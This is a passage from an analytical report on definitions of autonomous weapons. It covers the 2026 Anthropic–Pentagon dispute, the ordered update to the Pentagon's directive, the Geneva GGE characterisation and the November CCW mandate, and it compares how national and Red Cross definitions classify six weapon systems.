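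The three wordings classify some weapons differently. Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous under the directive because it selects and engages missiles by itself. It is probably not fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense, since a sailor is watching and can stop it, and it certainly involves humans in Parnell's sense.

The munition with no radio link is also autonomous under the directive. People could dispute whether it takes humans out of the loop "entirely" for the same reason that lawyers could argue over "completely" in the Paris Declaration. Parnell's phrase might exclude no weapons, because people are involved in launching every weapon. So both sides could sincerely reject autonomous weapons without humans and still disagree about whether the department could put Claude in this munition.

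Amodei's statement is also unclear about partially autonomous weapons, which it describes only as being "like those used today in Ukraine", where armies use many kinds. In a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, for example, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could continue and strike after losing its signal, according to Just Security. Such a drone might be semi-autonomous under the directive because an operator selected its target group. That reasoning would not cover a drone that found its own target after losing contact, and the statement does not specify how Anthropic would classify one.

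Better definitions would have helped but would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about who should set the limit. The department has a reasonable case, since governments, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how they fight wars. If a contract bans something that neither party has properly defined, a commander may have to wonder during an operation whether a supplier will object. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) later addressed this worry by instructing agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

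Anthropic had a reasonable case too. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company was declining in advance to sell its product for a use it considered unsafe, as suppliers of other goods also do. It also had grounds for not relying on "any lawful use", because no law bans autonomous weapons as such and the directive is a policy that the department can waive or rewrite. If Anthropic had accepted the phrase, its models could have been used in any autonomous weapon that complied with the law and with whatever version of the directive was then in force.

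Anthropic said the new contract language "made virtually no progress" on either use, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that the language came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". If the department really had no interest in weapons without human involvement, an exception for them would have restricted it little in the short term. It could still have objected to the precedent, since every supplier might then ask for its own exceptions.

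The department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term Amodei said was reserved for American adversaries. It had also threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Liang calls the government's actions against the company in February and March coercive and unprecedented. The dispute went on to the courts.

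Much of what the armed forces did with Claude was never in dispute. A program that analyses intelligence or helps plan an operation is not a weapon, so it falls outside both Anthropic's exception and the directive, even if its output affects which targets people choose. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software leading to an attack as a weapon system. If the department did so, some uses that Anthropic had accepted might come under the rules for autonomous weapons.

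### The order to update the directive

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The purpose was to keep up with AI while ensuring that the systems the department adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but it came about three months after the dispute.

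The order did not specify whether the update should make procedures stricter or lighter. The memorandum says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI, which suggests lighter procedures. But it also requires every AI system to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor how it operates and correct it as needed. A strict reading would be a problem for an AI munition that nobody can communicate with after launch. The department could answer that it corrects the munition between missions by studying the results and changing the software.

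A week later Gallego (2026), a United States senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update of the directive would pose to American troops and their allies. Gallego asked what the department would do to reduce those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Just Security called for a modest revision that would keep the existing classes and clarify their boundaries.

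Congress was considering rules that would be harder for a president to change. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang, the bill would explain the phrase by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. These requirements go well beyond the directive and, read literally, would rule out the munition with no radio link. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version left far more to the Pentagon, and it was unclear whether Congress would pass the Senate text.

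The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public report that the department had issued the update, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

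## The Geneva text of 2026 and the choice between a treaty and a non-binding instrument

On 4 September 2026, the GGE adopted a report that describes autonomous weapons, in paragraph 25, in terms that the United States, Russia and China all accepted. Diplomats call the description a "working characterisation" because states can still change it, and it does not ban or permit anything by itself. The other agreed "elements" deal with the law, human control and accountability, and no state took on a new obligation by accepting them.

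The wording kept changing until the last hours. UNODA (2026) lists the final report, two drafts of it, and two earlier versions of the chair's "rolling text". The United Nations transcripts explain many of the changes, but they are unofficial and generated by speech-recognition software, so quotations from them may contain small errors. The quotations below from paragraph 25 come from the drafts and from the understandings that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record a few hours before the adoption, so they may differ slightly from the adopted text.

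### What each phrase brings in and leaves out

By August 2026 the draft described an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons, combined with other technology, that can "identify, select and engage" a target when no operator intervenes. By the last day, "can" had become "is capable of". Subparagraph 25A dealt with targets chosen in advance. A weapon still counts as autonomous if someone has determined only "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".

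| Wording | What it brings in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Identify, select and engage" | A munition that matches a signal to a stored profile, picks a radar and dives at it | Arguably a mine that explodes under a certain weight; drones that choose among targets analysts have already identified |
| "Is capable of" | The same munition, although its makers built it to destroy equipment; a drone whose autonomous mode is not its main one | A drone whose software cannot attack without an order |
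| Potential targets or their characteristics | A munition sent to attack any tank of one model in a valley | Nothing |
| "Specific group of targets" | Nothing | A missile fired at a ship its crew has chosen; a swarm sent against one formation of tanks |

The second phrase concerns what the weapon is capable of, but the fourth depends on whether the crew has determined the target in a particular attack. The description therefore covers a drone with an autonomous mode only when the crew lets the drone choose the target. This partly answers Britain's complaint that definitions based on capability ignore the controls on a weapon. It also means that a government cannot settle whether the description covers a drone at the time it buys it.

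### Why "identify" came back

The July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target after activation without further intervention, which was close to the American definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, whether to add "identify" became one of the most debated questions of the September 2025 session. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that in December the chair restored the word and added a subparagraph on target parameters to address the objections.

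To fall within the description, a weapon now has to perform all three functions. Norway told the group on 31 August 2026 that accepting this had been "a big concession", and that it had agreed only because the new subparagraph kept weapons with preset parameters inside the description (United Nations transcript). South Africa wanted the text to say "positively identify", so that the description would require some certainty about the target. Norway pointed out that this would have excluded weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, which are the weapons states should worry about most.

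The 2024 draft had two other provisions that were missing by December 2025. One listed exclusions from the description, including mines. The organisation Article 36 accepted that other treaties deal with mines but noted that mines fit the description. Without the list, the case for excluding mines rests mostly on the word "identify", although the drafts since December also let states exclude types of weapon later.

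The other provision extended the description to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 supported it as a guard against "bad-faith interpretations". The provision would have covered a weapon whose operator approves every strike within two seconds without looking, roughly the rubber stamp Human Rights Watch had in mind in 2012. The later drafts dropped it, so a government can say that this operator intervenes and the weapon is therefore not autonomous. This was probably a bigger loss than anything that followed from "identify", though delegates seem to have argued about it much less.

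### Purpose, capability and lethality

Israel and India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel argued that the CCW's existing protocols define weapons by their design, and that design shows what a weapon is for. In its own proposal that week, China wanted the text to include a purpose of killing people. India said that "designed to" was not a red line. It also distinguished the phrase from "primarily designed to" in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which it said had led to disputes. Under that protocol, a government can argue that a munition made for another purpose, such as producing smoke, is exempt even if it burns people.

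Norway gave the most convincing reply. It called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove" and said that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that armed forces can use for several purposes. A test based on killing people would therefore cover only weapons meant to attack people directly. It would leave out the radar-hunting munition and a drone that hunts tanks, even though tanks have crews.

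The understandings that in den Bosch recorded on 4 September characterise systems by what they can do. According to the United Nations transcript, the characterisation does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, and the group "considered and did not adopt" proposals to include either criterion. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a weapon can be semi-autonomous because of what its owner intends it to do.

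States had a similar argument about lethality. The United States, Israel and India wanted the text to say that the weapon engages targets "with lethal force", and Russia proposed "causing death to a person". Russia feared that the text would otherwise cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which it considered outside the group's mandate. Norway objected that nobody could then classify a weapon until it had been fired. South Korea suggested adding the words about lethal force but keeping subparagraph B, under which a weapon still counts if it only injures people or destroys objects.

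The outcome was probably similar to this compromise. In den Bosch recorded that "is capable of" governs everything after it, "including the manner of engagement", which suggests that a reference to lethal force was added to the paragraph. If so, the reference excludes very few weapons, since almost anything with a warhead is capable of killing.

The group also discussed weapons whose parts are in different places. A drone might detect a vehicle, a computer on a truck might select it, and a missile launched from somewhere else might strike it. Russia insisted that the description cover such networks as well as single devices. Israel worried that the phrase "functionally integrated" would also cover sources of information that are not part of the weapon. The United States proposed the wording "whose integrated functions enable the system" to do the three tasks, and several delegations were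 ready to accept it.

### A specific group of targets

The first sentence of 25A, which China wanted to delete, stops a government from counting the choice of a type of target as the choice of a target. The second sentence, added in June 2026, is harder to justify. Norway called the June draft "a marked step back". Some governments wanted to keep familiar weapons out of the description, particularly fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves to a target the crew has picked.

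Pakistan warned that the second sentence could cancel the first. Armed forces usually determine groups of targets by their characteristics, so a commander could call "all tanks in this district" a group, and the weapon would no longer fit the description. The Red Cross and several governments therefore preferred "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to have determined each one. Bangladesh said in the afternoon session recorded by the United Nations that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets".

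In den Bosch kept his own word order, because a group of individually chosen targets would just be several specific targets, making the word "group" redundant. But the understanding he recorded gives Pakistan most of what it wanted. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If the system selects which objects within a category to attack, it still fits the description. This understanding is close to the "specific target group" in the American directive.

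Brazil's objection concerned the time between launch and strike. A missile reaches its target soon after launch, while the crew still knows roughly what is there. But a munition might circle for two days waiting for one particular command vehicle. Because its crew has determined a specific target, the munition is outside the description, even if the vehicle has since parked beside a clinic. Brazil proposed that the crew must also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland, which called the second sentence a loophole, supported the proposal, as did Switzerland, Panama and New Zealand. The understandings do not mention time or circumstances, so the gap apparently remains.

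How much weight the understandings carry is uncertain. As chair, In den Bosch read them out in a formal session and invited comments, and no delegation objected. The following week Colombia asked for future work to build on them as well as on the report. But they are a chair's statements about the text, and a government that dislikes one in 2028 can say that it agreed only to the words of paragraph 25. States may revise those words anyway.

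### Control and human judgement

The July 2024 draft prohibited weapons that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement". By the rolling text of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS had replaced this prohibition with a statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with the law. States "should" ensure it, among other things, by:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
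- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including by learning;
- making sure that the weapon can be switched off in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

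These measures are more concrete than anything in the American declaration or the summit texts, though none of the measures includes a number. A munition with no radio link could satisfy them if its crew limited it to a small area and a short search, and if it destroyed itself when it found no target. Taken literally, the last measure would also have stopped autonomous weapons from targeting soldiers, which campaigners have wanted for years. But in August 2026 Stop Killer Robots still complained that the text did not address weapons that target people, so either the restriction had been removed by then or it was not meant to cover soldiers.

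During 2026 the formula changed to "control and human judgment". Britain preferred this order, explaining on 31 August that people exercise judgement, while states put measures of control in place over their systems. With this wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A government could count a software limit on the search area as the control and the decision to set that limit as the judgement. Italy's description of the adopted report supports this reading, since it includes control exercised "directly or indirectly". The formula can therefore easily be read to allow weapons that nobody supervises after launch.

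The December draft was firmer on accountability. States, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States "must" ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. They must also prevent and suppress violations, and have effective ways to investigate, report and act on incidents. The 2024 draft had required only a reporting mechanism. States "should" provide understandable controls, instructions and training to help people use the weapons responsibly.

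Some of this became weaker in the final week, when the chair amended two of the accountability paragraphs to reflect differences in countries' legal obligations. He reduced one to what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. A week later, France listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects needing more work.

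### What disappeared in the last week

In March, Belgium had warned delegates against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs until everybody could agree, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Austria thought something similar had happened. At a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, it regretted "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced at the last minute.

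One well-documented deletion is the December draft's instruction to states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed that paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, but that "should" risked weakening obligations states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision.

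Other delegations' complaints give a fair idea of what else went:

- Brazil missed the references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which the July 2024 draft contained and, by Nigeria's account, so did the draft of June 2026. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something, so its loss also affects accountability.
- Brazil also found that the final text did not recognise the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The December draft had prohibited their use, and this was its clearest restraint on a munition sent to search too large an area.
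- France listed limits on a weapon's ability to modify its own mission among the missing elements, together with legal reviews of modified systems. The United States agreed that the group had needed more time on the reviews.
- Cuba and Panama regretted the removal of ethical considerations.

The adopted text omits the limits on a weapon changing its own mission, even though France had treated that ability as the mark of a fully autonomous weapon since 2019. Turkey had referred to a paragraph on mission parameters hours before the adoption, so the group probably cut or weakened it that night. The non-governmental organisation INHR had warned the same week that a weapon could remain nominally under human control while pursuing aims its commander never intended.

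Delegations disagreed about how much was left. Cuba said that the group had eliminated prohibitions on use and failed to reflect the two-tier approach. France saw "clear prohibitions", and Spain said that the report followed the two-tier approach. Brazil called the prohibitions "diluted", which is probably the most accurate description. The ICRC (2026) had written in August that the characterisation "must not be weakened or reduced in scope". The ICRC did fairly well on that point, since the group rejected the tests based on purpose. Most of the weakening was in the rules that would apply to the weapons described.

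### Turkey's reservations

Turkey joined the consensus but first read a long statement into the record. It understood every "must" in the text to reflect only a state's existing obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to review new weapons, so it said it would review weapons according to its own obligations. It also did not accept that the "must" provisions describe customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

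Turkey held that the text sets no new legal standard on human control and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon could act autonomously, including to defend itself, within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Turkey also said that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

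Much of Turkey's position was compatible with what others had said. In den Bosch had also told delegations that they were not drafting a treaty, and many of them believed that the "must" provisions only restated existing law. But on Turkey's reading, a government could endorse the whole report and carry on as before. Turkey said so openly, and other governments could conclude the same because the text's legal status was undecided.

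### What governments wanted next

The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. At the September meeting, governments said what they wanted from the next mandate.

Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It considered existing law sufficient, thought each state should decide the form of human control, and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States praised the characterisation and asked for several more years of work, with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to share information voluntarily about how they apply the law. These steps would be useful, but a government that wanted to postpone a treaty could ask for them too.

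Britain called for a mandate that built on the report and could "command broad support", without saying whether it should lead to a treaty. France said the mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but was ready to accept whatever could win consensus. Germany wanted to work on "a meaningful instrument" but did not specify its legal form. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee preparing the question, wanted to develop prohibitions and regulations under a mandate bold enough for real progress but balanced enough to keep everyone involved. None of the four made a treaty mandate a condition, so none was likely to block a compromise.

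Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand insisted on negotiations. Panama doubted that another round of talks was worth the cost and proposed limiting it to five days of meetings if the mandate stayed the same. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had renewed their joint appeal for binding rules. They said the conference "offers the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

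### The November compromise

The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the CCW's members gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. According to the legal news service Jurist, they will wait until the group has drafted it to decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group is to recommend one of the two.

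At the conference the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued again that existing law already covers the weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. By the middle of the conference Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The count comes from a campaign, and being open to negotiations is a much weaker position than supporting a treaty. Still, a clear majority was willing to start negotiations, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough.

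The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had prevented further progress. The Red Cross said it "regrets" the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Under the old mandate, the group only formulated elements of an instrument, so drafting the instrument is real progress. The progress is smaller for a government that wanted binding rules, because the United States or Russia can still refuse them at the end of 2028.

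### Treaty or non-binding text

Singapore made the strongest case against hurrying. It accepted that many regard a binding instrument as the gold standard, but argued that a premature one would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such weapons, said an instrument's effectiveness would depend on whether states were ready to accept it.

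Austria replied in effect that waiting also carries risks, and warned, as it had in 2018, of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Turkey's statement is a good example, since Turkey accepts the text but interprets most of it as requiring no change to Turkish practice. Bangladesh argued that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them, and that the calculation gets harder once armed forces depend on the technology. That is plausible, though it may already be too late to persuade the leading military powers.

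Switzerland wants a binding instrument within the CCW but is open to a combination of binding and political commitments. States might, for example, put the prohibitions in a protocol and leave testing, training and the design of controls to a declaration that they could update more easily. This split would suit the subject fairly well, because the prohibitions mostly repeat existing law and so would require relatively little of states, while the practical measures need to keep up with the technology. However, the limits on area, time and types of target, which would do most to restrain the radar-hunting munition, could easily end up in the non-binding part.

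The deleted paragraph on manufacturing illustrates a disadvantage of leaving the form open. Governments that feared a treaty would not accept "shall", and governments that wanted one could not accept "should" for something they considered an existing duty, so the group ended up with no paragraph. The same problem is likely to recur in 2027 and 2028. Some states might agree to stricter wording if they knew the result would be a declaration, and if they knew it would be a treaty, they could at least argue about which obligations they were prepared to accept.

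States that lose patience could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 2023, 164 states supported a resolution there that Austria had introduced with 43 co-sponsors (ICRC, 2024). In 2025, 156 voted in committee for a resolution that the United States and Russia opposed. These votes did not commit anyone to negotiate, so they overstate support for a treaty made without the military powers. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the CCW. Russia, India and South Korea also opposed splitting the work between forums.

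In 2024, Article 36 recommended that states work through the General Assembly. It correctly expected them to weaken the draft, but they reached an agreement in Geneva, which it had thought unlikely. It also did not believe that the CCW would ever conclude a treaty. The two-year mandate gives states until the end of 2028 to test that prediction.

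## Which weapons each definition covers

The Geneva text gave governments a shared description of autonomous weapons but did not replace their own definitions, so what a pledge about "fully autonomous" weapons covers still depends on which definition its author has in mind. The simplest way to compare the definitions is to apply them to the same systems. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, offers diplomats a catalogue of realistic situations for analysing these weapons, but six systems are enough to show where the main definitions disagree.

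Some governments have changed their wording over the years, so the choice of text matters. The French definition used here is the 2021 one for "fully" autonomous weapons, the British one dates from 2011, and the American one comes from the 2023 directive. The Chinese definition is the list of five characteristics, all of which are required. The Geneva definition is the opening sentence of paragraph 25 as the GGE adopted it, read with the paragraph's provisions on who chose the target. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes that sentence. Under the Geneva definition, a set of weapons and other technology must be able to identify, select and engage a target when no operator intervenes, "in a way that results in loss of life".

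### The Red Cross definition

The Red Cross definition from 2016 covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

In 2014, the Red Cross introduced the idea of critical functions, the automated tasks in a weapon that raise legal and ethical concerns. Modern weapons automate many tasks, such as navigation and checking themselves for faults, and hardly anyone objects to most of them.

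*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) shows that the list of critical functions has changed over time. In 2014 the Red Cross treated acquiring and tracking a target as separate from selecting it, but a year later it treated identification and tracking as part of selection. In 2025 it proposed that the GGE make "identify" a separate function again, defined as scanning the surroundings and matching a person or object against a stored profile. The Red Cross's 2026 study of the law defines autonomous weapons more briefly, as weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention.

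The Red Cross deliberately made the definition broad enough to include some existing weapons, so that governments could examine what makes those acceptable and which new ones might not be. Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, prefers this approach over definitions based on a weapon's relationship with people or the complexity of its technology, but finds the wording vague. Hayir would count a function as critical if it matters for compliance with humanitarian law.

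### What the six systems do

Phalanx is the oldest of the six systems still in wide use. The gun entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. A sailor can stop the gun, but in automatic mode it searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without input from an operator, according to Sari.

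An encapsulated-torpedo mine is a capsule moored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. The best-known example is the American Captor, a Cold War weapon that released its torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) explains that people program the sounds a naval mine responds to, but that the mine then selects and attacks targets without an operator.

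The Israeli Harpy searches for radar signals in an area chosen before launch. It compares each signal with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without a person approving the target. Sari contrasts it with HARM, an American missile that also destroys radars but homes in on one the crew has already identified.

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with a warhead. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that it had been used against retreating forces in March 2020 and said it had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Hayir summarises the passage as a report of the first fully autonomous attack by such a weapon, but the panel's phrase describes what the drone could do and does not establish that it chose a particular target by itself. STM, the manufacturer, later denied that it can attack without an operator's command. Sari adds that even if the panel was right, its account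 does not show that the drone did earlier targeting work, such as checking the intelligence or deciding that a target was lawful. None of the definitions based on functions requires that work, so the Kargu-2 meets them if it found and attacked targets as the panel described.

The fifth system is a strike drone that finishes its attack alone after a person picks the target, like those Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025. Missiles that lock on to a target after launch work similarly. The United States told the GGE in September 2025 that an operator generally fires such a missile expecting it to find the particular target the operator intends to hit.

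The last system, targeting software, helps people find targets but does not attack them. Project Maven, an American program, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly combines phone, image and location data to suggest targets, for example by checking that a suspect phone is at a certain address. A person then decides whether to attack.

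### The results

The table entries are interpretations of each definition's wording. No government has ruled on most of these cases, and government lawyers could contest some entries. The Kargu-2 entries assume that the UN panel described the drone correctly.

| System | France (2021) | Britain (2011) | China (2018, 2022) | United States (2023) | Red Cross (2016) | Geneva (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
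| Phalanx in automatic mode | Not covered: keeps to its task | Not covered: follows fixed rules | Not covered: a sailor can stop it | Covered: selects targets itself, even if supervised | Covered: finds and attacks targets unaided | Covered: capable of killing, whatever its purpose |
| Encapsulated-torpedo mine | Not covered: cannot change its task | Not covered: follows fixed rules | Not covered: attacks only matching sounds | Not covered: the directive excludes mines | Covered: finds and attacks targets unaided | Disputed: is matching a sound "identifying"? |
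| Harpy | Not covered: hunts only what its crew sent it to hunt | Not covered: does not understand intent | Not covered: attacks only radars and does not learn | Covered: the crew chooses a type of target | Covered: finds and attacks targets unaided | Covered: the crew chooses a type of target |
| Kargu-2, as the UN panel described it | Not covered: no report that it changed its mission | Not covered: no report that it understood intent | Not covered: no report that it learned in flight | Covered: finds its own targets | Covered: finds and attacks targets unaided | Covered: finds its own targets |
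| Drone that finishes its attack alone | Not covered: a person sets the target | Not covered: does not understand intent | Not covered: a person picks the target | Not covered: semi-autonomous | Disputed: does tracking count as selecting? | Not covered: a person determines the specific target |
| Targeting software | Not covered: a person approves each target | Not covered: only makes recommendations | Not covered: a person approves each target | Not covered: not a weapon system | Not covered: does not attack | Not covered: a person approves each target |
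| **Total covered** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **3** | **4, and 1 disputed** | **3, and 1 disputed** |

The French, British and Chinese definitions cover none of the six systems. Most of the systems fail several conditions, so a small change in wording would not alter the result. Even without an off switch, Harpy would fall outside the Chinese definition because it attacks selectively and does not learn.

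The French result depends on the year. In 2016 France defined these weapons by "a total absence of human supervision", with no link of any kind to the chain of command. A Harpy or a Kargu-2 out of contact with its crew might have met that condition, although France also wrote that weapons of the kind it defined did not exist. The broad definition in France's 2024 plan would cover at least the Harpy and the Kargu-2. The British result is historical, since the government no longer has an official definition.

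The Geneva text appears to cover Phalanx, even though the navy uses it to destroy missiles rather than to kill people. The chair's understandings in the United Nations transcript rule out a test based on purpose, and a rapid-fire gun can kill. Britain suggested to the GGE in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets within parameters set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. That argument is hard to make under the Geneva text, because a weapon still counts when people have chosen only a category of targets.

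The mine is harder to classify. Sari writes that mines merely react to their surroundings, without comparing possible targets, and that the GGE regards an existing CCW protocol as sufficient for them. This is convincing for a mine that explodes when somebody steps on it. But an encapsulated-torpedo mine distinguishes a submarine from a trawler by sound, much as Harpy does with radar signals. The protocol also deals with mines used on land. The best argument for leaving this mine out is that governments did not have it in mind.

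The Red Cross wording, unlike the other definitions, leaves some doubt about whether the drone is covered. It treats tracking as part of selecting, so a drone that tracks its target without human help does part of the selecting. The drone is probably not covered, because a person has already intervened by choosing the target. This holds only while the drone pursues that target. If the aircraft the operator chose has left and the drone attacks another of the same model, the drone has selected a target under all three broad definitions.

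A count of six systems does not measure how many of the world's weapons each definition covers. These six include several borderline cases, and the broad definitions would cover a smaller share of a list with more homing missiles. The counts of zero are still informative, because Harpy and the Kargu-2, as the panel described it, are close to what most people would imagine on hearing that a government had renounced autonomous weapons.

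### Taddeo and Blanchard's comparison

In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions dating from 2012 to 2020. Governments had formally endorsed some of them, and the others came from official documents. Ten were from states and the other two from the Red Cross and NATO. They found four recurring features: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use.

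Taddeo and Blanchard found that some governments treat autonomy and human control as opposites. The French text of 2016 included the lack of any link to commanders in its definition. Taddeo and Blanchard object that people can still control how they use a machine that is able to work without them. Phalanx, for example, does not need the sailor who watches it. If governments treat autonomy and control as separate, they can discuss how much control they want without first agreeing on how autonomous a machine is.

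In the sample, only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning. Taddeo and Blanchard consider its absence from the others a serious omission. A weapon that learns is harder to predict and may have changed since lawyers reviewed it. But the count would be different if the sample had included Germany's 2018 definition, which required learning, instead of its 2020 text. It is also not obvious that learning belongs in a definition. France and China both used it to narrow the category, and Harpy raises questions about human control even though it does not learn.

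Taddeo and Blanchard also object that none of the definitions specifies which steps of an attack people delegate to the machine. This is a little unfair to the Red Cross, which lists searching, detecting, identifying and tracking.

They then propose a definition of their own, which they call value-neutral because it identifies the weapons without judging them. An autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent that meets these conditions:

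- It can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network.
- It may also be able to change its transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next. This is how the definition accounts for learning, but learning is optional.
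- People deploy it to exert physical force against an object or a person.
- To do this, it can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.

A weapon can meet the conditions with or without human control. A *lethal* autonomous weapon is one whose goal is to use force against people.

Of the six systems, this definition covers Phalanx, Harpy and the Kargu-2. It also seems to cover the drone that finishes its attack alone, because the last condition contains the word "or" and the drone attacks without intervention, even though a person selected the target. An ordinary homing missile would qualify for the same reason. The mine is again borderline. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude landmines because they only react to a trigger, but a torpedo that steers towards a submarine does more than that. The definition probably excludes targeting software because the software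 does not exert force, though one could argue that it identifies targets for that purpose.

The definition is useful because it describes machines in terms that an engineer could check, unlike "understanding intent". But it is less neutral than Taddeo and Blanchard suggest. Their choice of "or" rather than "and" brings many more weapons into the category, and governments argued over the same choice in Geneva because they knew it would affect weapons they own. The condition for lethal weapons also excludes Harpy, which is designed to destroy equipment. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves quote an earlier UNIDIR report's prediction that political and strategic motives would drive the debate over definitions.

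### What a narrow definition is good for

Supporters of a narrow definition want it to cover the weapons that nobody should have and leave out those that nearly everybody accepts. In 2025 some delegations to the GGE wanted the definition to cover a weapon only if it performed every critical function by itself, because they feared restrictions on weapons that they already used lawfully. That fear was reasonable, since a navy that had to give up Phalanx would lose a defence against missiles that arrive too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot, probably without making any civilians safer.

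The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's article points out that a treaty requiring a person to approve every attack would ban Phalanx along with anti-ship and anti-tank mines. Governments would have to withdraw these weapons or write exemptions for them. The article offers a very narrow definition, under which a fully autonomous weapon defines a class of targets, selects a target and attacks it, all without external control. Phalanx and naval mines do only the last two, so the article calls them "two-thirds autonomous". Its only example of a fully autonomous weapon is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films.

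The example also shows that a ban based on the narrow approach would not cover today's weapons, including the ones that worry people. Sari explains that in practice people choose the category of targets and the weapon searches for members of it. A weapon that handled every step, from deciding what was worth attacking to checking the intelligence, would need computing power and data that even a headquarters does not yet combine in a single automated process.

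Taddeo and Blanchard agree with earlier critics that definitions like Britain's and France's distract from existing weapons and make a promise to ban autonomous weapons sound stricter than it is.

A ban based on a narrow definition can be worthwhile even if the weapon does not exist yet, and governments may find it easier to agree to one before their armed forces depend on the weapon. But the ban has to describe something that engineers might plausibly build and commanders might want. The French definition does this better than the Chinese one, because a commander might want a drone that could change its own mission.

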